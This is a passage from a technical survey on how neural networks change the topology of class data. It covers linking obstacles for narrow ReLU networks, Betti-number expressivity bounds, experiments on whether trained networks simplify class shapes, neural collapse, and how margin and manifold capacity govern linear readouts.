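The middle column bears most directly on whether Betti numbers matter. A narrow ReLU network can merge pieces and fill holes, yet still fail to separate two classes because of how they are arranged relative to each other, which doesn't affect the Betti numbers of either class.

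### One extra unit

Extra width also lets a network separate linked classes. For ReLU networks with d inputs and one output, d + 1 is the minimum width needed to approximate every continuous function arbitrarily closely at all points of a bounded region. *Minimum width for universal approximation using ReLU networks on compact domain* (Kim, Min and Park, 2023) lists this result, by Hanin and Sellke, among the known thresholds. One such function equals 0 on the first class and 1 on the second, like the ratio of distances in the previous section. A network that approximates it closely sends each class into its own short interval, so it computes the label without unlinking the rings in three-dimensional space.

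| Task for a ReLU network with d inputs and one output | Width needed |
|---|---|
| Approximate any continuous function at every point of a bounded region | d + 1 |
| Approximate it on average, with large errors allowed on a small volume | d (but at least 2) |
| Label any finite set of distinct points correctly | 2 |

The second row is Kim and colleagues' own result, and it makes the impossibility theorem matter much less in practice. The theorem rules out only 100% accuracy on the complete rings. If the two rings are thickened into solid tubes and points are sampled from them, some width-3 ReLU network classifies the points with over 99.9% accuracy, and another does even better.

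The third row comes from Hernández and Zuazua (2024), in *Constructive Universal Approximation and Finite Sample Memorization by Narrow Deep ReLU Networks*. For any N distinct points from M classes, they construct a network of width 2 and depth 2N + 4M − 1 that labels every point correctly. The first layer projects the points onto a line. Two complete linked rings would overlap on any such line, but a finite number of points can be kept distinct by choosing a suitable direction. Later layers use the flat part of ReLU to merge points with the same label. For 6,000 points in two classes, this takes 12,007 layers. Wider networks can be far shallower. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, built networks whose width times depth grows roughly as √N, provided the points are not extremely close together.

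Smooth classes M and N can require a ReLU network of width d + 1 only if their dimensions, m and n, add up to at least d − 1. If m + n is smaller, a network of width d can always separate them. The directions between points of M and points of N then cover at most m + n dimensions of the (d − 1)-dimensional sphere of directions, so they miss some direction v. Projecting along v keeps the classes disjoint in d − 1 dimensions, where a network of width d has the one extra unit it needs.

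### Training on interlocked rings

Ren and Lim drew 6,000 points from two thickened, interlocked rings and trained networks of width 3, with 30 random starts for each setting. The table gives the mean percentage accuracy on held-out points, with the best run in brackets. The residual networks' scores are from their separate comparison, which stopped at depth 8.

| Depth | ReLU | GELU | ReLU with skip connections |
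|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84.3 (92.8) | 89.3 (92.9) | 97.5 (100) |
| 5 | 77.1 (92.5) | 90.0 (100) | 98.5 (100) |
| 8 | 63.1 (92.6) | 91.1 (100) | 97.5 (100) |
| 12 | 57.7 (91.6) | 91.2 (100) | – |
| 20 | 50.3 (54.4) | 52.8 (90.1) | – |

Plain ReLU networks never exceeded 92.8%, while the other two types reached 100% in their best runs. This is consistent with the theorem, and it shows that training can separate the classes when the architecture allows it. Ren and Lim call the limit of about 90% a topological ceiling, but the theorem does not explain that number, because there are width-3 ReLU networks with much higher accuracy that training did not find.

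Training clearly fails elsewhere in the table too. A ReLU layer can pass nonnegative values through unchanged, so a deep network can represent everything a shallower one can. Yet mean accuracy fell from 84.3% at depth 3 to 50.3% at depth 20, which is no better than guessing. GELU networks can unlink the rings, but their average run was no better than the best ReLU run. The comparison with residual networks is also uneven, because each residual block contains two layers and Ren and Lim trained the residual ones with a slightly different optimizer.

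Measurements inside the best depth-5 network of each type give more direct evidence. The rings start 0.83 apart. In the ReLU network, the gap shrinks to 0.06 after the first layer and 0.00 after the second. The rings therefore collide, as the theorem requires of any network that does not leave them linked. In the GELU network, the gap narrows to 0.11 while the linking number drops to 0, then widens to 1.41 by the last layer. With skip connections, the gap narrows to 0.38 and ends at 3.73.

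### Linked spheres in higher dimensions

The pattern is less clear in five dimensions. Ren and Lim placed k separate copies of a linked pair of spheres there and trained networks with five layers of five units each. These are the best test accuracies, in percent, from 100 random starts.

| Linked pairs (k) | ReLU | ReLU with skip connections | GELU | Swish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.6 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 97.0 |
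| 2 | 98.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 | 98.2 |
| 5 | 93.5 | 94.1 | 92.5 | 92.0 |
| 10 | 87.9 | 85.4 | 91.1 | 91.6 |
| 20 | 84.5 | 83.6 | 88.6 | 88.9 |
| 50 | 80.2 | 80.9 | 84.8 | 84.3 |

Skip connections help with a single pair, where they also raise the mean from 89.4% to 97.0%. They do worse than plain ReLU at k = 10 and k = 20, and are only 0.7 points ahead at k = 50. GELU and Swish lead plain ReLU by 3 to 4 points from k = 10 onwards, but both trail it at k = 5. Ren and Lim suggest that a monotonic network need only misclassify a small patch around each link, and that these patches take up less of the volume in higher dimensions, so the obstacle becomes apparent only with many links.

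That may explain why plain ReLU does so well at k = 1, but not why residual networks, which can fold, fall to 81% at k = 50. Five layers may be too few for so many links, or training may not find the right folds. Either problem could also explain much of plain ReLU's shortfall.

Varying the network's width also suggests that topology is not the main limit on accuracy. For ten linked pairs of three-dimensional spheres in seven dimensions, the theorem applies to ReLU networks of width 7, and the obstacle disappears at width 8. Mean accuracy was 87.9% at width 7 and 86.7% at width 8, then rose gradually to 95.4% at width 14 and 99.6% at width 35. If topology were the main limit, we would expect a jump at width 8. The gradual rise looks more like the usual benefit of a larger network.

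### Linking in photographs

Ren and Lim looked for linking in a real dataset, CIFAR-10. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so they reduced it to three numbers by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. They joined neighbouring images of each class into a graph, found closed loops, and computed linking numbers between the loops of different classes. They repeated this 11 times with newly altered copies of the images. Of the 45 pairs of classes, 27 were linked in more than 70% of runs and 8 in fewer than 30%.

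They then trained convolutional networks with no skip connections and no layer wider than the input. On deer and dogs, which were linked in 91% of runs, the best non-monotonic activation scored 90.8% and the best monotonic one 89.6%, a gap of 1.2 points. On frogs and ships, which were linked in 18% of runs, the gap was 0.1 points. Adding skip connections removed the deer–dog gap, as the theory predicts. But the experiment compares only two pairs of classes, and accuracy on frogs and ships was already near 98%, which left little room for a gap.

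Across all 45 pairs, the frequency of linking had a correlation of about 0.48 with how often networks confused the two classes, compared with 0.41 for average pixel distance. If confusion arose because monotonic networks cannot unlink classes, the correlation should be weaker for networks that can. At the greatest depth without skip connections, it was 0.50 for GELU, which is non-monotonic, and 0.44 for ReLU, which is monotonic. A simpler explanation is that deer and dogs look alike, so their images both overlap in three dimensions and are hard to tell apart.

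Projection is an even bigger problem. Two loops have no linking number in 3,072 dimensions because they can be moved past each other, but their projections into three dimensions may well interlock. In 20 random projections, Ren and Lim found linking in 31 to 43 of the 45 pairs, compared with 21 under principal component analysis in the same test. Smooth classes could pose a real obstacle in pixel space only if their dimensions added up to at least 3,071. Ren and Lim describe the evidence as correlational and make no claim about linking in the full pixel space.

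### How many holes a network can handle

Linking concerns networks of fixed width. Related work studies how the number of pieces and holes a network's decision region can have grows with the network's size. *Topological Expressivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Ergen and Grillo, 2024) counts these using the Betti numbers of the region in input space. If one class fills a thousand holes in the other, a perfect classifier needs a decision region with at least a thousand holes.

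Their construction also uses folds. Two ReLU units can fold the interval from 0 to 1 so that each half covers the whole interval. Four units do this for both sides of a square, which lays its four quarters on top of one another. Ten such layers, with 40 units in total, divide the square into 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 small squares that all later layers process identically. If one more hidden layer then draws a ring around one corner, the ring reappears at every matching corner, which gives about 260,000 rings in the input. In general, the number of holes can grow exponentially with depth.

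Ergen and Grillo show that a ReLU network with d inputs and hidden layers of widths n₁, …, n_L has class regions whose Betti numbers, which count pieces and holes, are at most of order (n₁n₂⋯n_L)^(d²). The exponent is only d for the number of pieces and for holes of the highest dimension. With L and d fixed, these bounds are polynomials in the widths, so a shallow network needs exponentially many units to match the Betti numbers a deep one can reach.

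Two hidden layers can still produce regions with arbitrarily large Betti numbers if the layers are wide enough. Ergen and Grillo left open whether some shapes require more than two hidden layers. Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026) proved in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* that none do, because a ReLU network with two hidden layers can exactly reproduce any ReLU network. Adding more layers therefore affects how many units a region requires, but not which regions are possible. This result is consistent with the linking theorem because that theorem limits width, while Brunck and colleagues allow as much width as necessary.

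These bounds matter for classification only when one class fills the gaps in the other, since holes alone do not stop a hyperplane from separating two classes. Beshkov (2026), in *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks*, studies the reverse process, in which a network creates holes. A ReLU network with 2 inputs, 8 hidden units and 3 outputs can turn a filled disc into a closed surface around a void by sending the disc's whole edge to one point, so a hole in a representation need not come from the data.

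### Wide networks and narrow bottlenecks

Most large networks violate more than one condition of the linking theorem. ResNet-50 has skip connections, and its first layer turns 150,528 input values into 802,816. Transformers usually combine skip connections, attention and a non-monotonic activation such as GELU. A single layer wider than the input is enough to violate the conditions. *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* recommends including such a layer because, with d + 1 units for a d-dimensional input, a network can give one label to two disconnected regions. Linking does not in principle prevent these large networks from separating classes, although training may still fail to separate them.

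The obstacle is more likely to arise in networks with bottlenecks. Ren and Lim apply the theorem to autoencoders, networks that compress their input to a few numbers and then reconstruct it. Suppose two classes lie in a flat d-dimensional part of the input space and are linked there. If the encoder's first step compresses the input to d units and all activations are monotonic, the autoencoder cannot make the classes linearly separable, however many dimensions the input has. Adding a wide non-monotonic layer before the compression removes the obstacle.

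Ren and Lim also point to narrow maps inside large models, such as the projections in a single attention head, and advise designers to use extra width, skip connections or non-monotonic activations around them. The theorem matters less there because the skip connection around an attention layer carries the full-width representation past it. None of their experiments tests a bottleneck in a large model. In a plain monotonic bottleneck, the obstacle can arise for smooth classes of dimensions m and n only if the bottleneck has at most m + n + 1 units. The risk is therefore greatest when designers compress a representation to about as many units as the inputs have independent ways to vary.

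## Whether trained networks simplify the topology of their classes

The theorems so far concern what a network can or cannot do to its classes. Finding out what trained networks do takes experiments, and the best-known ones are by Naitzat and colleagues. They argue that deep networks work by changing topology, turning a class with a complicated shape into a single piece without holes. In most of their measurements, the number of pieces and holes falls with depth. It is less clear how much of this fall is real, and even a real fall would not show that the readout needed it.

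### Three data sets with known holes

Nobody knows the topology of the set of all cat photographs, so Naitzat and colleagues built three data sets with known Betti numbers.

| Data set | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| D-I, in the plane | Nine discs (β₀ = 9) | The plate around them (β₀ = 1, β₁ = 9) |
| D-II, in space | Nine solid rings (β₀ = 9, β₁ = 9) | Nine solid rings, each interlocked with one from A (β₀ = 9, β₁ = 9) |
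| D-III, in space | Nine hollow spheres (β₀ = 9, β₂ = 9) | A larger sphere around each and a ball inside each (β₀ = 18, β₂ = 9) |

No hyperplane separates the classes in any of the three. The networks had four to ten layers, mostly 15 to 50 units wide, and a last layer of two units, one per class. The activation was tanh, ReLU or leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by 0.2 instead of replacing them with zero as ReLU does. For each design, the researchers collected at least 30 networks that labelled every training point correctly and got about 0.01% of new points wrong.

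Counting pieces and holes at every layer requires a distance that still makes sense after a layer has stretched the data. The researchers linked each point to its k nearest neighbours and defined the distance between two points as the fewest links on a path between them, regardless of the links' lengths. They then built a Vietoris–Rips complex by joining points at most two links apart. They chose k (14 for D-I, 35 for the others) and the two-link limit so that the original data gave the right Betti numbers, and kept these settings for all layers.

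The Betti numbers of class A fell in all three data sets, nearly always to those of a single piece without holes. They fell fastest with ReLU and slowest with tanh, where they occasionally rose from one layer to the next. The loops of the interlocked rings lasted longest. In shallower networks, most of the change happened in the final layers. In a smaller example, a ReLU network with three units per layer learned to tell five discs from the square around them. From layer 2 to layer 8, the discs formed 5, 4, 4, 4, 2, 1 and 1 pieces.

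Width also made a difference on D-I. Networks with six units per layer simplified class A faster than networks with 50, and a three-unit bottleneck in an otherwise 15-unit network seemed to force a large drop. On D-II and D-III, the difference between widths of 15 and 50 was negligible, so the evidence for an effect of width comes from D-I alone.

### Handwritten digits at three scales

Naitzat and colleagues then studied real data, including MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They compressed each image to 50 numbers and trained ten-layer networks, with ten units in each hidden layer, to tell one digit from the other nine. The table gives the sum β₀ + β₁ + β₂ for the digit 0 by layer, where layer 0 is the compressed image.

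| Activation | Scale | Layer 0 | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.5 | 525 | 106 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 2.5 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaky ReLU | 1.5 | 525 | 182 | 38 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaky ReLU | 2.5 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaky ReLU | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| tanh | 1.5 | 525 | 356 | 233 | 156 | 30 | 9 |
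| tanh | 2.5 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 1 | 4 |
| tanh | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

At scale 1.5, the count for the ReLU network falls from 525 to 1 by layer 6. At scale 3.5, it is 1 from the start, so the network has nothing to simplify. For the tanh network, the count at scale 2.5 drops to 1 at layer 3 and then climbs to 14 at layer 5, while at scale 3.5 it ends higher than it began. The researchers could pick the scale that gave the known topology of the synthetic data, but the topology of the digits is unknown, so it is hard to say which row describes it.

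The zeros probably form a single piece at scale 1.5, despite the total of 525. If the researchers used the step-counting distance here too, two points belong to the same piece at all three scales whenever a chain of links joins them. The total of 1 at scale 3.5 then implies a single piece at scale 1.5 as well. The other 524 features would then be loops and voids so small that they fill in once points three steps apart are joined. We would expect small gaps like these in a finite, noisy sample of a shape with no holes.

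### A fall that merging cannot explain

The leaky ReLU results raise a more basic doubt. Leaky ReLU is one-to-one, so a layer that uses it can merge two points only if its weight matrix does. In the standard networks for D-I, the first layer maps two coordinates to 15, and the later hidden layers keep 15. Trained weight matrices practically always have full rank, so no points merge before the last step, which maps 15 units to two. Until then, class A consists of nine separate discs. Yet the measured number of pieces declines across the layers, and more steeply than with tanh.

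The same reasoning applies to tanh, and Naitzat and colleagues acknowledge that tanh cannot change topology in exact arithmetic. They attribute the decline to rounding, because a computer stores the tanh of a large enough number as exactly 1. But this does not explain the decline with leaky ReLU, which never levels off.

A change in distances alone can produce such a decline. Suppose a class consists of two discs of radius 1, centred at (0, 0) and (0, 3), with 1,000 sampled points in each. A layer that shrinks the vertical axis by a factor of 10,000 merges no points, but it turns the discs into two thin strips, one just above the other. Each point's nearest neighbours are then those with a similar horizontal position, and about half of them belong to the other disc. The neighbour graph therefore joins the discs, and the measured number of pieces falls from two to one. As with the stretched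 square, a readout can compensate by rescaling one weight.

### Computing which points a network merges

A ReLU network's weights determine which inputs it merges. The network divides the input space into convex regions, within each of which the same units are active. In each region, the first K layers therefore act as the single matrix Q_K W_K ⋯ Q₁W₁ plus an offset, where Qᵢ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit in layer i and a 0 for each inactive one. *A rank decomposition for the topological classification of neural representations* (Beshkov and Einevoll, 2024) sorts the regions by the rank of this matrix. Where the rank is lower than the number of dimensions the data need, the network flattens the data and can change their topology.

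For example, the layer (x, y) ↦ (ReLU(x), ReLU(y)) has rank 2 where both coordinates are positive, rank 1 where only one is, and rank 0 where neither is. It sends a circle of radius 1 around (−2, −2) to a single point, which destroys the loop. A circle of radius 1 around the origin keeps its loop, since its image follows a quarter-circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1), then straight lines to the origin and back to (1, 0). Flattening can also add loops. If a layer sends n separate arcs of a circle to the same point and merges no other points, the image has n loops.

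Narrow layers flatten more than wide ones. With ten inputs and ten units, only one of the 1,024 patterns of active units avoids flattening, the one in which all ten are active. With ten inputs and 50 units, only about three patterns per million have fewer than ten active units and so cause flattening. Beshkov and Einevoll found the same trend in random layers with up to 100 inputs and 100 units, which fits the effect of width on D-I.

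They also found that training lowers the rank. In a four-layer MNIST classifier with over 98.4% test accuracy, the average rank around test images started at about half the width of each layer and was far lower by the end of training. In the last layer it approached 7, and the digits are estimated to vary in 7 to 13 independent ways. The rank around random noise fell much less.

Whether training simplifies class topology depends on the task. Beshkov and Einevoll trained networks to predict the sum of 20 squared inputs. Training reduced the average number of active units when the sum was rounded to two or three levels, and increased it when the target was the exact sum. But these networks minimised squared error, which is lowest when all inputs at one level produce the same output. An accurate linear readout requires only that scores fall on the correct side of zero, so the experiment links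 the merging of inputs to this kind of target more than to classification in general.

Rank does not capture every merger. A network that computes |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has full rank on both sides of zero, yet it sends −1 and 1 to the same output. Beshkov (2026), in *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks*, calls this an overlap and finds such cases by using a linear program to search one region for a point with the same output as a given point in another. The method then glues the matching points together in the original data and counts the pieces and holes of the result, so it needs no distance between representations. Beshkov proves that the count is correct if the part of the data set in each region is convex.

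To compare the gluing method with ordinary persistent homology, Beshkov trained networks to bend a line of 500 points into various curves. In one case, the ends of the curve came close without touching. Persistent homology found a loop, while the gluing method correctly found none. In another, the network brought points together, and both methods found two loops. But the gluing method missed a hole in at least one of the ten further examples.

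Beshkov then repeated the experiments on D-I, D-II and D-III with 30 ReLU networks for each, using smaller samples for two of the datasets. The Betti numbers again fell rapidly when measured with the step-counting distance, but all of them fell more slowly with the gluing method. Much of the early simplification therefore seems to be geometric, with parts of a class moving close together or changing shape while remaining distinct.

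The new method examines only regions that contain sampled data, so it can miss mergers elsewhere. It can also report false mergers, because the matching point must lie in the right region but may not belong to the data. It takes too much computation for large networks. Its exactness is not obviously an advantage for studying readouts, because it counts two pieces a billionth of a unit apart as separate, although no practical readout would treat them differently.

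### Other networks and other measures

Topological complexity does not always fall from layer to layer. Wheeler, Bouza and Bubenik (2021), in *Activation Landscapes as a Topological Summary of Neural Network Performance*, measured it with persistence landscapes, which turn a barcode into a set of curves. Longer bars give taller and wider curves, and the size of the curves measures complexity. According to the survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023), complexity in 11-layer ReLU networks rose through the first layers before falling in the last ones. In seven-layer bottleneck networks with near-perfect accuracy, it fell at first and then rose on average in the last layers.

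These results conflict with a steady simplification, but the measures differ too much to compare directly. Doubling all distances does not change Betti numbers or step counts, whereas it multiplies the size of a landscape by 2^1.5, or about 2.8, unless the analyst rescales the data first. A rise in landscape size at the end of a network may therefore reflect longer distances, more holes or both.

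In *Topological Simplification in Predictive Coding Networks*, Shaw, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the approach of Naitzat and colleagues to predictive coding networks, which settle on their activations through repeated exchanges between neighbouring layers and can run in reverse to reconstruct an input from a label. The researchers trained networks with eight hidden layers to at least 99.9% accuracy on data like D-I, and recorded the average layer at which pieces disappeared. Smaller networks simplified earlier, with rank correlations between size and timing of 0.72 to 0.79, which supports the earlier finding about width.

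Predictive coding networks simplified the topology of their classes 3.6 layers later, on average, than ordinary networks of the same size and accuracy. Designs that simplified later also tended to reconstruct inputs better (the correlation between timing and reconstruction error was −0.58). So accuracy does not determine when a class simplifies. A network that has to preserve information for reconstruction can keep a class in separate pieces through more layers and still classify just as well.

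The timing measure is biased because Shaw and colleagues use the lowest count reached so far, which ignores any later rise. It would miss a pattern like the one in Wheeler's bottleneck networks. On MNIST, Shaw and colleagues again had to choose a scale. They tried scales from 0.1 to 0.9 and concentrated on 0.2 and 0.3, because the digits fell into fragments in most layers at smaller scales and quickly became connected at larger ones.

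For larger networks, the evidence is thin. *Characterization of topological structures in different neural network architectures* (2024) reports that the number of one-dimensional features, or loops, grows with depth in ResNet18, the opposite of simplification, and is similarly large in other residual networks. But the number of zero-dimensional features in ResNet18 hardly varied, as happens when one counts every bar, because n points always give n zero-dimensional bars. Such a count includes short bars, so the growth in loops may be weak evidence about the underlying shape.

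*HOLE* (2025) examines ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, on CIFAR-10. Classes merge with one another at a smaller scale in ResNet-50 than in the transformer. This comparison describes the gaps between classes in late layers but does not test whether each class loses pieces and holes as it passes through the network.

### Whether classification needs the simplification

Naitzat and colleagues conclude that networks gradually simplify complicated shapes until the classes become linearly separable. The lifted ring showed that classes can become separable without this simplification. Their experiments could still have shown that trained networks depend on it in practice, but the researchers did not fit a linear probe at each layer, so the results do not show whether the Betti numbers fell before or after the classes became separable.

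Some of their networks classified well without fully simplifying the topology of the classes. In the last layer of the tanh network for MNIST, the digit 0 still had extra pieces or holes at all three scales. In a data set of genuine and forged banknotes, the ReLU network merged the genuine notes into one piece, but the tanh network left them in two. The researchers counted these networks as well trained, which for real data meant a test accuracy of 95% to 98%.

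*Topology of Out-of-Distribution Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) extends the claim to many classes. It predicts that a well-trained network will turn each class into one piece without holes, and argues that the network could then classify the data correctly because each class would occupy its own part of the output space. But a class in nine pieces can also have its own part of the output space, as long as no other class overlaps it.

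Some of the simplification follows from the design of the output. The last layer of the networks for D-III has two units, and no set in a plane can enclose a void, so the nine voids of class A must disappear by that layer, whatever the weights are. The network then converts its two scores into probabilities that add up to 1. These lie on a line segment, which rules out loops as well, so only the number of pieces can still depend on the weights.

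Thorough training brings most of the pieces of a class close together in the output probabilities. Naitzat and colleagues trained their networks for up to 18,000 passes through the data, until the outputs were concentrated near 0 and 1. Suppose nine pieces of a class have score differences (the score of the correct class minus that of the other) spread between 10 and 20. All nine are on the correct side, with wide gaps between them. When the scores are converted to probabilities, every point is above 0.9999, so the pieces almost coincide.

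Training continues in this direction even after the network stops making errors on the training data. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is log(1 + e^(−s)) for two classes, where s is the correct class's score minus the other's. The loss falls from about 0.31 at s = 1 to about 0.00005 at s = 10 but never reaches zero, so the network can always lower it by increasing s for points it already classifies correctly.

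### Neural collapse

The end point of this process is called neural collapse. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse During the Terminal Phase of Deep Learning Training* (2020), Papyan, Han and Donoho studied image classifiers that kept training after reaching almost zero training error. They described four tendencies in the last layer before the readout.

1. The representations of the training examples in each class contract towards their average.
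2. The class averages become equally long, measured from their common centre, and spread out at equal angles. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(C − 1), which is −1/9 for ten classes.
3. The readout's weight vector for each class lines up with that class's average.
4. The readout gives the same answer as a rule that picks the nearest class average.

A simplified calculation shows why the contraction lowers the loss. Suppose no representation can be longer than r, as penalties on large weights or normalisation layers tend to ensure. For a readout with direction w, the score w·z is then highest only at z = rw/‖w‖. If the network can move each training example freely, it minimises the loss by mapping the whole class to that point.

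The lifted ring also illustrates this. A plane separates it from the disc by height alone, so the ring's horizontal coordinates add to its vectors' length but not to the score. Shrinking both coordinates to a fraction c of their size leaves more of the length for height. The classes stay separable for every c from 1 to 0, and the ring keeps its hole until c reaches 0. In this example, the hole closes because training keeps reducing the loss long after the readout has stopped making errors.

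Petri and Leitão argued in *On the Topological Expressive Power of Neural Networks* (2020) that once classes are separable, their topology is irrelevant to a linear classifier. Beshkov accepts that the classifier does not need simpler classes, but objects that the argument does not describe real networks, where neural collapse simplifies the classes anyway. The two positions are compatible because Petri and Leitão's concerns what a readout requires, while Beshkov's concerns what training produces.

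Collapse is also a limit that no network reaches exactly. Nine discs shrunk to a millionth of their size are still nine discs, and a step-counting distance would stay the same, because uniform shrinking leaves every point with the same neighbours. So uniform contraction doesn't explain the falling counts in the experiments on D-I to D-III. The network has to contract unevenly enough to change which points are neighbours, or merge points.

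Later work, such as *Feature Learning in Deep Classifiers Through Intermediate Neural Collapse* (Rangamani et al., 2023), looked for collapse in earlier layers too. But collapse concerns training examples, and new members of a class can still spread out around the class average. It also depends on training well past zero error and on having few enough classes, because equal angles between C class averages require at least C − 1 dimensions. A language model with 100,000 possible next tokens and a representation of a few thousand dimensions cannot produce that arrangement. It also rarely gets near zero training error, because the same text can continue in many ways.

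## How margin, size and dimension affect a linear readout

Training can keep changing the class sets long after a hyperplane can separate them, as in neural collapse. These changes can make a good readout much easier to learn. The difficulty depends on the margin, on how far and in which directions each class spreads, and, for many readouts, on where its points are dense, none of which Betti numbers measure.

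### The mistake bound

The perceptron's mistake bound shows how margin affects learning. The perceptron starts with the weight vector w = 0 and takes labelled representations z one at a time, predicting each label y, which is +1 or −1, as the sign of w·z. It changes w only after a mistake, by adding yz. If no representation is longer than R and some hyperplane through the origin separates the classes with margin γ, the perceptron makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes, regardless of the number of examples or their dimension.

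To prove this, let u be the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to the hyperplane and points towards the +1 class.

1. Each mistake raises w·u by y(z·u), which is at least γ. After k mistakes, w·u is at least kγ.
2. Each mistake changes ‖w‖² by 2y(w·z) + ‖z‖². The first term is zero or negative because the perceptron got z wrong, so the rise is at most R². After k mistakes, ‖w‖ is at most R√k.
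3. Since w·u cannot exceed ‖w‖, kγ is at most R√k, and so k is at most (R/γ)².

For example, let class A be a ring of radius 4.5 around (5.5, 0), and let class B be its mirror image around (−5.5, 0). The points farthest from the origin are 10 away, so R = 10, and the points nearest the vertical axis are 1 away, so γ = 1. The perceptron therefore makes at most 100 mistakes. If the rings instead have radius 4.95 and centres at (5.05, 0) and (−5.05, 0), R is still 10 but γ is 0.1, and the limit rises to 10,000 even though each class still has one piece and one loop.

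The perceptron may make far fewer mistakes than the limit. If the examples arrive at random from a fixed source, the limit also bounds the error rate on new inputs. Averaged over the first 10,000 examples, that rate is at most 100/10,000, or 1%, for the wide gap. For the narrow gap the bound is 100%, which guarantees nothing. Doubling every distance changes neither result, because only the ratio of size to margin matters.

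### Same hull, different topology

We can also change the topology while keeping the geometry fixed. As with the lifted ring, filling a ring to make a disc removes its loop but doesn't change its convex hull, so the maximum-margin hyperplane stays the same. R also stays the same, because a weighted average of points is never farther from the origin than the farthest of those points. The mistake bound is therefore the same for the ring and the disc.

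The same holds for any classes with equal hulls. In the table, class A takes four forms within the square with corners (1, −1), (1, 1), (3, −1) and (3, 1). Class B is always A's mirror image across the vertical axis.

| Class A | β₀ | β₁ | Largest margin | Mistake bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four corners | 4 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| The outline of the square | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| The outline and a small disc in the middle | 2 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
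| The solid square | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

A hard-margin support vector machine picks the maximum-margin hyperplane, so it would learn the same readout from all four. Drilling a hole in a class, cutting it into pieces or joining two pieces with a straight bridge also leaves this readout unchanged, as long as the class's convex hull stays the same.

This applies to the complete sets, but finite samples can differ. A hundred random points from the solid square lie mostly inside it, so their hull is usually smaller than that of a hundred random points from the outline, and the margin appears wider.

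### Where the points are dense

Unlike strict support vector machines, most practical readouts respond to more than the hull. A soft-margin machine minimises ½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − sᵢ), where sᵢ is the score of training point i multiplied by its label, and C sets the penalty for points that score too low. It may leave a few points on the wrong side to get a wider gap between the rest. Logistic regression uses every point. A point's influence on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + e^s), which is about 0.27 at s = 1 and 0.0067 at s = 5. Forty points deep inside a class can therefore have about as much influence as one point near the boundary, other things being equal. Filling a ring adds many points, so it may well shift the readout.

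The objection is right, but the density of the points causes the shift. Suppose a readout assigns each point to the class with the nearest average, and that class A occupies the positions 1 and 9 on a line while class B occupies −1 and −9. With equal numbers of points at each position, the averages are 5 and −5, the threshold is 0, and the readout makes no errors. If nine-tenths of A's points are at 9, A's average rises to 8.2 and the threshold to 1.6, so the readout misclassifies the remaining tenth, even though A still has two pieces and the same convex hull. If A's points instead fill the interval from 1 to 9 evenly, the two pieces become one, but A's average is still 5 and the threshold is still 0, as in the first case.

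For logistic regression on separable classes, the influence of density also fades with training. Without a penalty on large weights, gradient descent turns the hyperplane towards the one with the maximum margin, but so slowly that a readout trained for an ordinary length of time can still differ noticeably from it.

### Rotating classes in place

A class can keep its exact shape and still become much easier to classify. Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026), in *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, took representations of ImageNet's 1,000 classes from DINOv3, a large vision model. Their readout scored each image by its dot product with every class average (scaled to length 1) and classified 85.5% of images correctly. When they randomly rotated each class around its own average, accuracy rose to 100%, even though the rotation preserves every distance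 within a class and therefore all its Betti numbers.

Before a random rotation, the images of a class varied strongly in the directions of a few similar classes. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the rotation spreads this variation over so many directions that hardly any of it points towards a particular rival. Avidan and colleagues found the same pattern in the language model Qwen3-32B, where the rivals of "cookie" included "food" and "delicious".

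The size of a class explained much less. Size here is the typical distance of a point from the class average, divided by the length of that average. Among 89 classes with sizes between 1.2 and 1.3, accuracy ranged from 61.8% to 99.6%. If classes varied equally in all directions, accuracy would start to fall only at sizes of about 20, above the largest observed value of 4.3.

### Manifold capacity

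In *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017) calculated how many classes of a given shape a linear readout can separate. They call the class sets manifolds, and their measure, known as manifold capacity, is based on a thought experiment.

1. Place P class sets in an N-dimensional space, with random positions and orientations.
2. Toss a coin to label each set +1 or −1. All points in a set share its label.
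3. Check whether a hyperplane through the origin separates the sets labelled +1 from those labelled −1.
4. Repeat with more sets. When N and P are large, the chance of success drops sharply from nearly 1 to nearly 0 at a certain ratio P/N. This ratio is the capacity, α.

If every set is a single point, α is 2, which follows from counting the labelings that a hyperplane can produce. If each set instead fills a flat D-dimensional subspace, the readout's weight vector must be orthogonal to all PD directions the sets span. This leaves N − PD dimensions for separating P points, and solving P = 2(N − PD) gives α = 2/(1 + 2D). Every bounded D-dimensional shape has a capacity between these limits. With D = 10 and N = 1,000, the maximum number of classes a readout can separate is between 95 and 2,000.

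Where a shape falls in this range depends on its *anchor points*. The weight vector of the maximum-margin hyperplane is a weighted sum of one point per class, w = Σ λᵢyᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is the anchor point of class i and no λᵢ is negative. The anchor point always lies in the hull of the class but can lie outside the class itself, as with the lifted disc and ring.

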